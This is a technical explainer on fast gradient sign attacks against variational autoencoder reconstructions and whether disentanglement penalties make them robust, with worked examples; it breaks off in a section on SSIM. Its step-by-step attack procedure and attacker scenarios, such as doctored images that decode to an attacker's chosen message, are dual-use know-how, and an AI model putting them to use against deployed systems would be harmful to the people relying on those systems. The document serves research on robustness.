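# Fast gradient sign attacks on variational autoencoder reconstructions, and whether disentanglement makes them more robust

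## Variational autoencoders, disentanglement and adversarial inputs

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input, usually an image, into a short vector called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Kingma and Welling introduced the design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and researchers have since used it to compress images, remove noise and look for structure in unlabelled data.

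An adversarial input is an input with a small, calculated change that makes a network's output wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this change in a single step by moving every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases a chosen measure of error. Such a change can spoil a VAE's reconstruction while the input still looks normal.

Many VAEs are trained with an extra penalty meant to disentangle their codes, so that each number in the code tracks only one property of the image, such as an object's horizontal position. Some researchers expect disentangled codes to resist attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that codes with statistically independent dimensions are more robust to adversarial attacks, and Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) still list robustness among the practical benefits of disentanglement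 in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. Both papers make this claim in their introductions, relying on other people's work.

### From image to code and back

For an image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension, which together define a Gaussian distribution $q(z|x)$ over latent codes. The model samples a code $z$ from this distribution, and the decoder maps $z$ to a distribution $p(x|z)$ over images. For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

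Two further distributions complete the model. The prior $p(z)$ describes the codes one expects before seeing any image, and Kingma and Welling took it to be a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The posterior $p(z|x)$ describes which codes could have produced a particular image. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly when the decoder is a neural network, so the encoder's $q(z|x)$ stands in for it. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

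$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The reconstruction term, $\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]$, is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image. The KL term subtracts the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This penalizes the information the code carries about an image, and the penalty grows as the image's code departs further from the prior. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model. The gap between the two equals the divergence between $q(z|x)$ and the true posterior.

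For example, suppose an image has four pixels, with the left column white and the right column black, and the code has two dimensions. Suppose the encoder outputs means of 1.2 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. To draw a code, one takes standard Gaussian noise $\eta$ and computes $z = \mu + \sigma\eta$, so noise values of 0.4 and −1 give the code (1.4, −1). If the decoder then gives the left pixels a 0.95 probability of being white and the right pixels 0.05, the reconstruction term for this single draw is $4\ln 0.95$, about −0.21. The KL divergence for Gaussians is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ per dimension, which is about 1.04 for the first dimension and 0 for the second. Subtracting it from the reconstruction term gives an objective of about −1.24.

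The second dimension adds nothing to the KL penalty because its distribution matches the prior, and for the same reason it carries no information about this image. Lang and colleagues call a dimension non-informative, or collapsed, when this holds on average over the data.

Writing the latent sample as $\mu + \sigma\eta$ also keeps the randomness outside the networks, so the path from input pixels to reconstructed pixels is differentiable. Training needs this, and so does FGSM, which uses the gradient with respect to the input.

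### What disentanglement means

Much of the field still uses the definition of disentanglement that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) adopted in *β-VAE*: each latent dimension is sensitive to changes in one generative factor and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. A generative factor is a property that varies in the process that produced the data.

To test this, they drew 737,280 small black-and-white images of a heart, an oval or a square, showing each shape in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. In a disentangled code for these images, sliding the heart to the right changes only the dimension for horizontal position. Their best-known model came close to this in 2017. Of its ten latent dimensions, one encoded horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while two together encoded rotation, roughly as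 a sine and a cosine. An ordinary VAE with the same architecture mixed at least two factors in nearly every dimension.

Statistical independence between dimensions is a weaker property than disentanglement. For example, a code might have one dimension for horizontal position and one for vertical position. If these are independent standard Gaussians, their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are too. But if the code used the sum and difference instead, moving the heart to the right would change both dimensions. Higgins and colleagues similarly noted that methods such as principal component analysis produce uncorrelated dimensions, but these need not correspond to the factors that generated the data.

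### Penalties that encourage it

The model that Higgins and colleagues proposed, the β-VAE, changes one thing in the VAE objective. It multiplies the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Raising β increases the penalty on information in the code. The hypothesis was that a model limited to little information, trained on data with independent factors, would find it most efficient to give each factor its own dimension. Raising β also blurs the reconstructions, and the four-pixel image shows why. A vaguer alternative to the sharp code above has a first dimension with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, and its decoder gives each pixel only a 0.7 probability of its correct colour. When the two codes are compared, a higher total is better.

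| | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp code, pixels 0.95 correct | −1.24 | −4.36 |
| Vague code, pixels 0.70 correct | −1.65 | −2.32 |

For the same image, training favours the sharp reconstruction at β = 1 and the vague one at β = 4. Higgins and colleagues saw the same effect at a larger scale, where disentangled models often gave blurry reconstructions and sometimes lost factors that alter only a few pixels. A 2018 follow-up, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, proposed gradually loosening the limit on information during training to recover some of the lost detail.

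The size of β means little out of context. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the shapes, 5 for chair images, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for celebrity photographs.

A more selective penalty came out of a closer look at the KL term. Averaged over the training set, Chen and colleagues showed, it splits exactly into three parts: the mutual information between image and code, the total correlation of the code, and a remainder that measures how far each dimension on its own strays from the prior. Total correlation is

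$$TC(z) = D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution obtained by pooling the codes of all training images. It is zero when the dimensions are independent of one another. Two Gaussian dimensions with a correlation of 0.8, for example, have a total correlation of about 0.51.

A β-VAE penalises all three parts at once, including the information that the decoder needs. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) kept the ordinary VAE objective and subtracted a total correlation term, $\gamma\,TC(z)$. This pushes the model towards independent dimensions without directly increasing the penalty on detail. Since total correlation is hard to compute, they trained a separate classifier to tell real codes from codes whose dimensions had been shuffled between images; the better it does, the more dependent the dimensions are. Chen and colleagues reached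 an equivalent objective, β-TCVAE, but estimated the term from each training batch. Both groups reported a better balance between disentanglement and reconstruction than with β-VAE.

A β-VAE may react less to an attack because its code is disentangled, or just because it passes on less detail. Using a total-correlation penalty helps separate these explanations, but only if the experimenter also checks how well the model reconstructs clean images.

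### A penalty is not a score

Papers often call a model disentangled because its training included one of these penalties. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained model is disentangled, so researchers determine this by computing a disentanglement score after training.

A higher penalty does not guarantee a higher disentanglement score. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues found that scores rose with β and then fell, because a code with too little capacity must squeeze several factors into the same dimension. Kim and Mnih noted that low total correlation is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. Their counterexample is a model whose encoder returns the prior for every image, which gives a total correlation of zero even though the code contains no information about the image.

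Disentanglement scores also have faults. Higgins and colleagues held one factor fixed across pairs of images, varied the rest, and used a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from the differences between codes. By this measure their β-VAE scored 99.2% on the shapes and the ordinary VAE 61.6%. But Kim and Mnih showed that a β-VAE could score 100% without encoding orientation, because the classifier could identify orientation by elimination when the codes showed position and size all varying. Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the best latent dimension carries about each factor than the second best does. It correctly gives a low score to the sum-and-difference code described earlier.

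*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019) is the most thorough examination of whether disentanglement penalties produce disentangled representations, with a theorem and a very large experiment.

The theorem concerns unsupervised learning, where the model is trained on images without the values of the factors. For any prior with two or more independent dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to transform the code so that its overall distribution stays the same while every new dimension depends on every old one. The sum-and-difference trick is the simplest example for Gaussians. If the decoder for the transformed code first undoes the transformation, the new model produces the same images with the same frequencies. Unlabelled images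 therefore can't show which of the two codes matches the real factors, however many there are. This makes unsupervised disentanglement impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

The theorem implies that a penalty by itself is not sufficient for disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues noted that disentanglement can still happen in practice, because real data has structure and a network's architecture may happen to suit it.

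The team trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths per method, seven data sets and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights). They then computed six scores for each model. The choice of training objective explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed. Good settings also didn't transfer reliably. When the team chose a setting using one score and data set, then applied it to a different, randomly chosen score and data set, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 54.9% of trials.

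They also found that the penalties act on something slightly different from what the scores measure. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of sampled codes, the noisy $z$ that the decoder receives in training. For the means $\mu$, which researchers usually take as the representation, total correlation generally rose. (One method, which penalises correlation between the means directly, was the exception.)

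These results are hard to reconcile with the strong relation between total correlation and disentanglement that Chen and colleagues reported in 2018. Their evidence came from two data sets and a score they had designed themselves, so the broader study deserves more weight. Its extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that different scores do not always identify the same models as disentangled. An attack experiment that compares one β-VAE with one ordinary VAE, each trained once and neither scored for disentanglement, therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of disentanglement.

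### Training and scoring since 2025

Recent work combines the same terms in different ways. Lang and colleagues (2026) use an objective with a β term, a total-correlation term and a target capacity that rises from zero during training. With particular settings, it reduces to the β-VAE or to Kim and Mnih's model. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits total correlation itself into smaller parts. *L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) learns β along with the model's other parameters.

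They first trained ordinary β-VAEs under many settings, and the results support the older warnings. Learning rate and batch size, as well as β, affected the disentanglement scores. Raising β from 1 to 2 improved disentanglement on the shapes data but made reconstructions somewhat worse. On MPI3D, another standard image dataset, values below 1 tended to improve both the scores and the reconstructions.

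Most disentanglement scores require data whose true factors are known, which in practice means synthetic images. Lang and colleagues offer an alternative that varies one latent dimension at a time and records which features of the decoder's output change. They report that it agrees well with the older scores where both apply. They also advise training each model several times and matching the dimensions between runs before drawing conclusions, because the dimension that encodes size in one run may encode position in the next.

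### Adversarial inputs without labels

For a classifier $f$, an adversarial input is an image $x^*$ that is close to an original image $x$ but receives a different label, so $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label $x^*$ should receive. Success is binary in both cases because it depends only on which label the classifier assigns.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, carried the idea over to VAEs. They kept the notion of a class by asking whether the reconstruction of $x^*$ belongs to a category of the attacker's choosing, as judged by a person or a separate classifier. An untargeted attack needs no categories at all. If $G(x)$ is the reconstruction that encoder and decoder together produce, the attacker looks for

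$$x^* \text{ that maximises } d\big(G(x^*),\, G(x)\big) \quad \text{while} \quad |x^*_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

where $d$ is some measure of difference between images and ε is the perturbation size. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) measures damage in this spirit, by mean squared error, though there the attacker perturbs the latent code and not the image.

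An attack on a reconstruction has no label to flip, so whether it succeeds depends on the measure $d$ and on a chosen threshold. Suppose the clean reconstruction of the four-pixel image has brightness 0.95 on the left and 0.05 on the right. One attack fades it to 0.75 and 0.25, a mean squared error of 0.04. Another swaps the columns, for an error of 0.81. Only the faded image is still recognisably the same picture, but the scale between the two is continuous and has no natural cutoff.

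Measured robustness also depends on which image the attacked reconstruction is compared with. A blurry model's reconstruction differs from the original image even without an attack, so comparing the attacked reconstruction with the original mixes reconstruction error with the effect of the attack. Comparing it with the clean reconstruction avoids this but favours models that reconstruct little. In the extreme case, Kim and Mnih's empty code, the output does not depend on the input, so a useless model has zero total correlation and perfect stability.

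A corrupted reconstruction does harm when someone relies on it in place of the original image. Kos and colleagues imagined two people who share a VAE and send each other only latent codes to save bandwidth. An attacker with a copy of the model puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and transmits its code, but the receiver's decoder produces an image of the attacker's choosing, perhaps a request for money. The same can happen when a system stores images as codes and decodes them later. A surveillance system that compresses its video this way could end up analysing footage of events that never took place. These scenarios, from 2017, were hypothetical, but VAEs are still used for compression. Lang and colleagues point to a 2025 application in classifying interference with satellite navigation.

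Some systems classify from the latent code $z$ and don't use the reconstruction. Any error an attacker introduces into $z$ then reaches the classifier, whether or not the reconstruction looks wrong to a person. Generative models have also been used as a defence, to remove perturbations from images before classification. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions against naively favouring that defence, since attackers can fool generative models too.

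## How the fast gradient sign method perturbs an input to spoil its reconstruction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM as an attack on classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Earlier methods ran a slow optimisation for every image, and Goodfellow and his colleagues wanted a method fast enough to produce adversarial inputs throughout training. A VAE provides the two things FGSM needs: a loss, which is a number the attacker tries to increase, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the input pixels.

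To attack an autoencoder, the attacker has to choose which image the loss compares the output with, and a different choice can give a completely different perturbation. A classifier doesn't require this choice because its loss compares the output with a label, which stays the same when the attacker alters the image.

### Deriving the perturbation

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss for an image $x$ and let $g = \nabla\ell(x)$ be its gradient. The gradient has one entry per pixel, and $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. For a small perturbation δ,

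$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. The limit on one pixel doesn't depend on the others, so each term can reach its maximum separately. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best change is +ε. Where it is negative, the best change is −ε. Either way the pixel contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$, which gives

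$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x)), \qquad \text{first-order gain} = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

For example, if the gradient is (0.8, −0.6) and ε is 0.1, the perturbation is (+0.1, −0.1) and the predicted gain is 0.14. The fast gradient value method, a variant listed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, changes the pixels in proportion to the gradient and does slightly worse under the same limit. Here it would add (+0.1, −0.075), for a predicted gain of 0.125.

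This sum is also why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. If an image has $n$ pixels and the average size of a gradient entry is $m$, the gain is $\varepsilon mn$. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this gain grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a 28 × 28 image in which every gradient entry has size 0.01, the gain from FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 0.784. Random changes of ±0.1 produce no gain on average and typically move the loss by only about 0.028 in either direction.

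In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), a network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. Training it on images with random ±ε noise reduced this only to 86.2%, while training it on FGSM inputs reduced it to 17.9%.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the limit allows. The loss is curved, but it always rises with the same weighted sum of the pixels, so the best direction never changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They expected the linear approximation to work for deep networks too, because their usual building blocks behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) describe the single step as a relatively inaccurate way to maximise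 the loss within the limit, and prefer many smaller steps for testing a network. For a VAE, FGSM can miss the most damaging perturbation even when both networks are linear, because squared error can rise in two opposite directions.

### From the loss back to the pixels

To attack a trained VAE, one keeps its weights fixed and does the following:

1. Pass the image $x$ through the encoder to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Either use the mean code, $z=\mu$, or draw noise $\eta$ and use $z=\mu+\sigma\eta$.
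2. Decode $z$ into a reconstruction and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the reconstructed pixels, through the decoder to the code, and through the encoder to the input pixels.
4. Take the sign of each entry of the resulting gradient, multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range back to the nearest allowed value.
6. Encode and decode the altered image to obtain the attacked reconstruction.

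Backpropagation applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. Training uses it to compute gradients for the weights, and the attack continues it back to the input to compute the gradient there.

The reconstruction of $x$ is $\hat x(x)$, and its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which reconstructed pixel $i$ changes with input pixel $j$. By the chain rule, $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) set out this product and note that the encoder's Jacobian can't have full rank, since the code is smaller than the image.

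*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) encodes simulated galaxy images of 33 × 33 pixels into ten numbers. To first order, the code responds to at most ten independent directions in the 1,089-dimensional input space, so a perturbation confined to the other 1,079 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. An attack therefore has to find the few directions that change the code, and it will do so only if the loss favours them.

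FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking every entry by a factor of a thousand leaves the perturbation unchanged. But when an entry is so small that rounding error determines its sign, the method still moves that pixel by the full ε, in an arbitrary direction. Ramanaik and colleagues found that gradients can become this small during backpropagation through layers that shrink some directions almost to zero. The problem was severe in NVAE, a large VAE with several levels of latent code, and much milder in their β-VAE and their model with a total-correlation penalty.

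Clipping has a large effect on black-and-white images, because a white pixel can't get brighter and a black one can't get darker. If the signs of the gradient are unrelated to the colours of the pixels, clipping cancels about half the changes. The clipped perturbation is still the best one to first order, since each pixel independently moves as far as the perturbation size and the valid pixel range allow.

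The significance of a given ε depends on the pixel scale and the type of image. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 for a photograph, about one step of an 8-bit image on their network's scale. For handwritten digits with values from 0 to 1, they used 0.25, reasoning that people could still read the digits. Ramanaik and colleagues tested their β-VAE on celebrity photographs with limits from 0.04 to 0.07.

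An attacker who wants a particular output reverses the sign of the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form for classifiers, which subtracts $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell)$ to reduce the loss for the chosen label. For a VAE, the loss can be the difference between the reconstruction and a chosen image. It can also be the difference between the latent codes of the input and the chosen image, in which case the gradient only has to pass through the encoder. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle compared both losses in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018), but they used an optimised attack rather than the fast gradient sign method.

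### Which image to compare with

For an untargeted attack, three losses based on squared error look almost interchangeable. In the table below, $\hat x$ without an argument is the clean reconstruction and $I$ is the identity matrix.

| Loss | Quantity to increase | Gradient at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving target | $\lVert (x+\delta)-\hat x(x+\delta)\rVert^2$ | $2(I-J)^\top(x-\hat x)$ |
| Fixed target | $\lVert x-\hat x(x+\delta)\rVert^2$ | $-2J^\top(x-\hat x)$ |
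| Clean reconstruction | $\lVert \hat x(x+\delta)-\hat x(x)\rVert^2$ | $0$ |

With the moving target, the attacker compares the reconstruction with the altered image. The gradient then has a part that passes through the model, $-2J^\top(x-\hat x)$, and a direct part, $2(x-\hat x)$, which comes from changing the target. The direct part exaggerates what the model already fails to reproduce. In the extreme case of Kim and Mnih's empty code, the output is the same for every input, so $J$ is zero and only the direct part remains. FGSM would raise this model's measured error even though its output can't change.

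This loss is still the right one when the attacked model compares an input with its own reconstruction. Novelty detectors do this, flagging an image as unfamiliar if an autoencoder reconstructs it badly. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) attacked several such detectors by raising the reconstruction error on familiar images and lowering it on unfamiliar ones. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) maximised a perceptual version of the loss to make generated images pass as real.

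When someone relies on the reconstruction in place of the original, as when two people exchange latent codes, the attacker cares about how much the output changes. The fixed-target loss measures how far the reconstruction is from the image the sender meant to transmit, while the clean-reconstruction loss measures how far it is from the reconstruction the receiver would have got without the attack.

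In code, whether the target moves or stays fixed can depend on a single detail. Automatic differentiation includes the direct part of the gradient if the program passes the same variable to the model as its input and to the loss as its target, but not if the target is a separate copy. The phrase "the reconstruction loss" alone therefore doesn't specify which attack a paper used.

The attack can use any differentiable measure of difference in place of squared error, including one based on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

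### A two-pixel autoencoder

A small autoencoder that can be checked by hand illustrates the difference. It takes two-pixel inputs, encodes each as a single number $z$, and adds no noise. The encoder computes $z = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and the decoder outputs $(0.6z,\ 0.8z)$. This is principal component analysis with one component and a mean of zero, so every reconstruction lies on a line through the origin.

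For the input (1, 0.5), the code is 1.00 and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.8). The difference between input and reconstruction is (0.4, −0.3), for a squared error of 0.25. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The moving-target gradient is $2(I-J)^\top(0.4, -0.3) = (0.8, -0.6)$. With ε at 0.1, FGSM adds (+0.1, −0.1) and the input becomes (1.1, 0.4). The code of this input is 0.98 and its reconstruction is (0.588, 0.784). Their squared difference is about 0.41, up from 0.25. (The linear approximation predicted 0.39. The rest comes from the curvature of the squared error.)

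The attack has worked well by the measure of its own loss, but the reconstruction has hardly changed. Adding (+0.1, +0.1) instead, an equally large perturbation, shifts the code seven times as far.

| Perturbation | Code | Error, moving target | Error, fixed target | Squared distance from clean reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.98 | 0.410 | 0.250 | 0.0004 |
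| (+0.1, +0.1) | 1.14 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.0196 |

The moving-target gradient, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the encoder's weights, (0.6, 0.8), so a perturbation along it changes the input without changing the code. This separates an image from its reconstruction efficiently. The code shifts from 1.00 to 0.98 only because taking the sign turns the direction slightly.

The fixed-target gradient is $-2J^\top(0.4,-0.3)$, and both its entries are exactly zero. The point (0.6, 0.8) is the closest point to (1, 0.5) on the line of possible reconstructions, so the difference between them is perpendicular to the line. The attacker can only move the reconstruction along the line, and a small step from the closest point doesn't change the distance to first order. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, even though moving the reconstruction in either direction along the line would increase the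 distance. In floating-point arithmetic the entries may come out as tiny nonzero numbers, in which case rounding error determines the perturbation.

A trained nonlinear VAE will rarely be at this exact minimum. The KL term pulls codes towards the prior, so the reconstruction is not quite the closest possible. The same encoder is also used for every image, so it won't find the best code for each one. For black-and-white images, training usually maximises the log-probability of the pixels, which has a different optimum from squared error.

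Suppose the KL term shrinks the encoder's weights in this example by 10% and leaves the decoder unchanged. The code for (1, 0.5) falls to 0.90, and the fixed-target gradient becomes about (−0.11, −0.14). FGSM now subtracts 0.1 from both pixels. This pushes the code further in the direction the KL term had already moved it, to about 0.77, and raises the fixed-target error from 0.26 to 0.30.

The moving-target attack may also do more harm to a real model than to the two-pixel one. The two-pixel encoder and decoder share their weights, so the input affects the code along the same directions in which the code affects the output. Training doesn't guarantee this. An encoder with weights (1.4, 0.2) also allows the decoder to reproduce every image on its line perfectly, and the moving-target attack is again (+0.1, −0.1), but it now shifts the code by 0.12 instead of 0.02.

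The example also leaves out clipping, which would matter if 1 were the maximum pixel value. The first pixel would then stay at 1, and the perturbation would shrink to (0, −0.1). Clipping can increase an attack's effect on the output even when it lowers the chosen loss. Here, the moving-target error would fall from 0.41 to 0.31, but the code would move to 0.92, four times as far from its clean value as under the unclipped attack.

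### Starting from a random point

The clean-reconstruction loss is at its minimum of zero before the input is perturbed, so its gradient there is zero for any differentiable model. The attacker must therefore take a small random step $u$ first and compute the gradient at the new point. To first order, this gradient is $2J^\top J u$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the reconstruction with respect to the input. Multiplying by $J^\top J$ strengthens the components of $u$ that change the reconstruction most and weakens those that change it little, so the attack moves towards directions that affect the reconstruction even though the first step is random.

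In the two-pixel model, a random start of (0.02, −0.01) raises the code by 0.004. The gradient there is about (0.005, 0.006), so FGSM adds 0.1 to both pixels. Limiting the total change to 0.1 per pixel gives a perturbation of (0.1, 0.09) and a code of about 1.13. A start that lowered the code would have produced roughly the opposite perturbation and the same amount of damage. The random start also makes the fixed-target attack work, because that attack has the same gradient in this model.

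Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, used the corresponding loss on the code, the squared distance between the mean codes of the clean and altered images. For a small perturbation δ, they approximated it by $\lVert J_{\mu}\delta\rVert^2$, where $J_\mu$ is the encoder's Jacobian. This loss has zero gradient at δ = 0 for the same reason. Because different starting points led to different adversarial inputs, they computed six for each image. Ramanaik and colleagues also measure distance from the clean code or the clean reconstruction, and begin from noise much smaller than the permitted perturbation.

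The size of the random start affects the attack's strength. Wong and colleagues draw it uniformly from −ε to ε for each pixel, take a signed step and clip the total back to ±ε. If the step has size ε and the start is independent of the step's sign, the attack moves a pixel only three-quarters of ε in the intended direction on average, whereas plain FGSM always moves it the full ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves a related result for classifiers, that the random start reduces the expected length of the perturbation and so makes the linear approximation more accurate. Two experiments that report the same ε may therefore have applied perturbations of different strength. Starting from very small noise, as Ramanaik and colleagues do, largely avoids the problem.

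### When β is part of the loss

An attacker can also reuse the whole training loss, which for a β-VAE is the reconstruction error plus β times the KL term. Kos and colleagues built one of their attacks of 2017 on the VAE loss. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla\ell = \nabla\ell_{\text{rec}} + \beta\,\nabla D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Increasing the KL term pushes the encoder's distribution away from the prior, whether or not this spoils the reconstruction. The larger β is, the more the KL term determines the sign of each pixel's change.

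To see how much difference it can make, add a fixed standard deviation to the two-pixel encoder, so that the code now has a KL term. Its gradient with respect to the input is the code times the encoder's weights, or (0.6, 0.8). Adding it to the moving-target gradient gives

$$(0.8 + 0.6\beta,\ \ -0.6 + 0.8\beta).$$

The second entry changes sign at β = 0.75. At β = 0.5, FGSM adds (+0.1, −0.1) and the mean code moves from 1.00 to 0.98. At β = 1, it adds (+0.1, +0.1) and the mean code moves to 1.14. The two networks have identical weights, and only β in the attacker's formula differs.

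Attacking each model with the gradient of its own training loss makes it hard to compare models with different penalties, because the attack changes along with the model and a difference in damage could come from either. Using the same reconstruction loss to attack every model removes this problem.

Ganguli and colleagues attack their VAEs with "the gradients of the loss", but they don't specify whether this loss includes the KL term, whether the target moves with the input, or whether they sample the code. On the galaxy images, their β-VAE uses a β of 10 and their proposed model uses 5. If they attacked each model through its full training loss, the two models received different perturbations even at the same ε.

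### Sampling the code

Sampling makes the gradient random. With $z = \mu + \sigma\eta$, a change in the input reaches the code through both the mean and the standard deviation:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = J_\mu + \mathrm{diag}(\eta)\,J_\sigma.$$

Here $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the encoder's two outputs. The noise also changes the reconstruction, and therefore the difference $x - \hat x$ that the attacker backpropagates, so two noise draws for the same image can produce different perturbations.

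When the code in the two-pixel model has a standard deviation of 0.5, the moving-target gradient doesn't change, because the noise moves the reconstruction along the line and $I-J$ cancels that movement. The fixed-target gradient, which was zero, becomes $\eta\,(0.6, 0.8)$. FGSM then adds 0.1 to both pixels if the draw is positive and subtracts 0.1 if it is negative. Either way, the mean code shifts by 0.14, the most that this ε allows, so the noise acts as a random start. If the attacker averages the gradient over many draws to get a better estimate, the gradient returns to zero and the attack fails.

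Averaging the gradient over several draws helps where its mean isn't zero. Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient entry is Gaussian, with a standard deviation twice the magnitude of the entry's true value. A single draw then gives the right sign about 69% of the time, and the pixel contributes on average 38% of its possible first-order gain. Averaging 16 draws raises these figures to about 98% and 95%.

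The KL term is lowest when every standard deviation is 1, so a larger β, used to encourage disentanglement, also encourages noisier codes. An attack based on a single draw of the code may then get more gradient signs wrong on a high-β model, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

Using the mean code, as Kuzina and colleagues do, avoids the randomness of sampling but ignores any harm the attacker could do through $\sigma$. In the two-pixel model, sampling adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. If the encoder's standard deviation depended on the image, an attacker could raise it to make the reconstruction worse on average, but the gradient at the mean code would not reflect this. The gradient of the expected loss accounts for effects through both the mean and $\sigma$, but computing it takes several passes through the model.

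Sampling affects the measurement of damage too. With a standard deviation of 0.5, two codes drawn independently for the same unaltered image typically differ by about 0.7, five times the shift from the best perturbation. Comparing one random reconstruction of the clean image with one of the attacked image would therefore mostly measure the noise. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by averaging the results of 128 attacks for each setting. Decoding the mean code for both images, or using the same noise for both, takes less computation.

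## How structural similarity falls as the perturbation grows

Experimenters often plot the damage from an attack on a VAE against the perturbation size ε, and they commonly measure that damage with the structural similarity index (SSIM). Engineers introduced SSIM in 2004 to judge distorted photographs, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) still called it the most widely used algorithm for measuring perceptual quality. But SSIM depends heavily on the type of image and on which two images the experimenter compares, so a falling curve doesn't always mean that the reconstruction is getting worse.

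### Comparing images window by window

SSIM compares two images through a small window that slides over both. For the pixels inside the window, let $m_a$ and $m_b$ be the mean brightness in each image, $s_a$ and $s_b$ the standard deviations, and $s_{ab}$ the covariance. The window's score is the product of three factors:

$$l=\frac{2m_am_b+C_1}{m_a^2+m_b^2+C_1},\qquad c=\frac{2s_as_b+C_2}{s_a^2+s_b^2+C_2},\qquad r=\frac{s_{ab}+C_3}{s_as_b+C_3}.$$

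The luminance factor $l$ is 1 when both windows are equally bright on average, and the contrast factor $c$ is 1 when their pixels vary equally. The structure factor $r$ is almost a correlation coefficient. It is close to 1 when the light and dark pixels are in the same places, and negative when one pattern resembles the photographic negative of the other.

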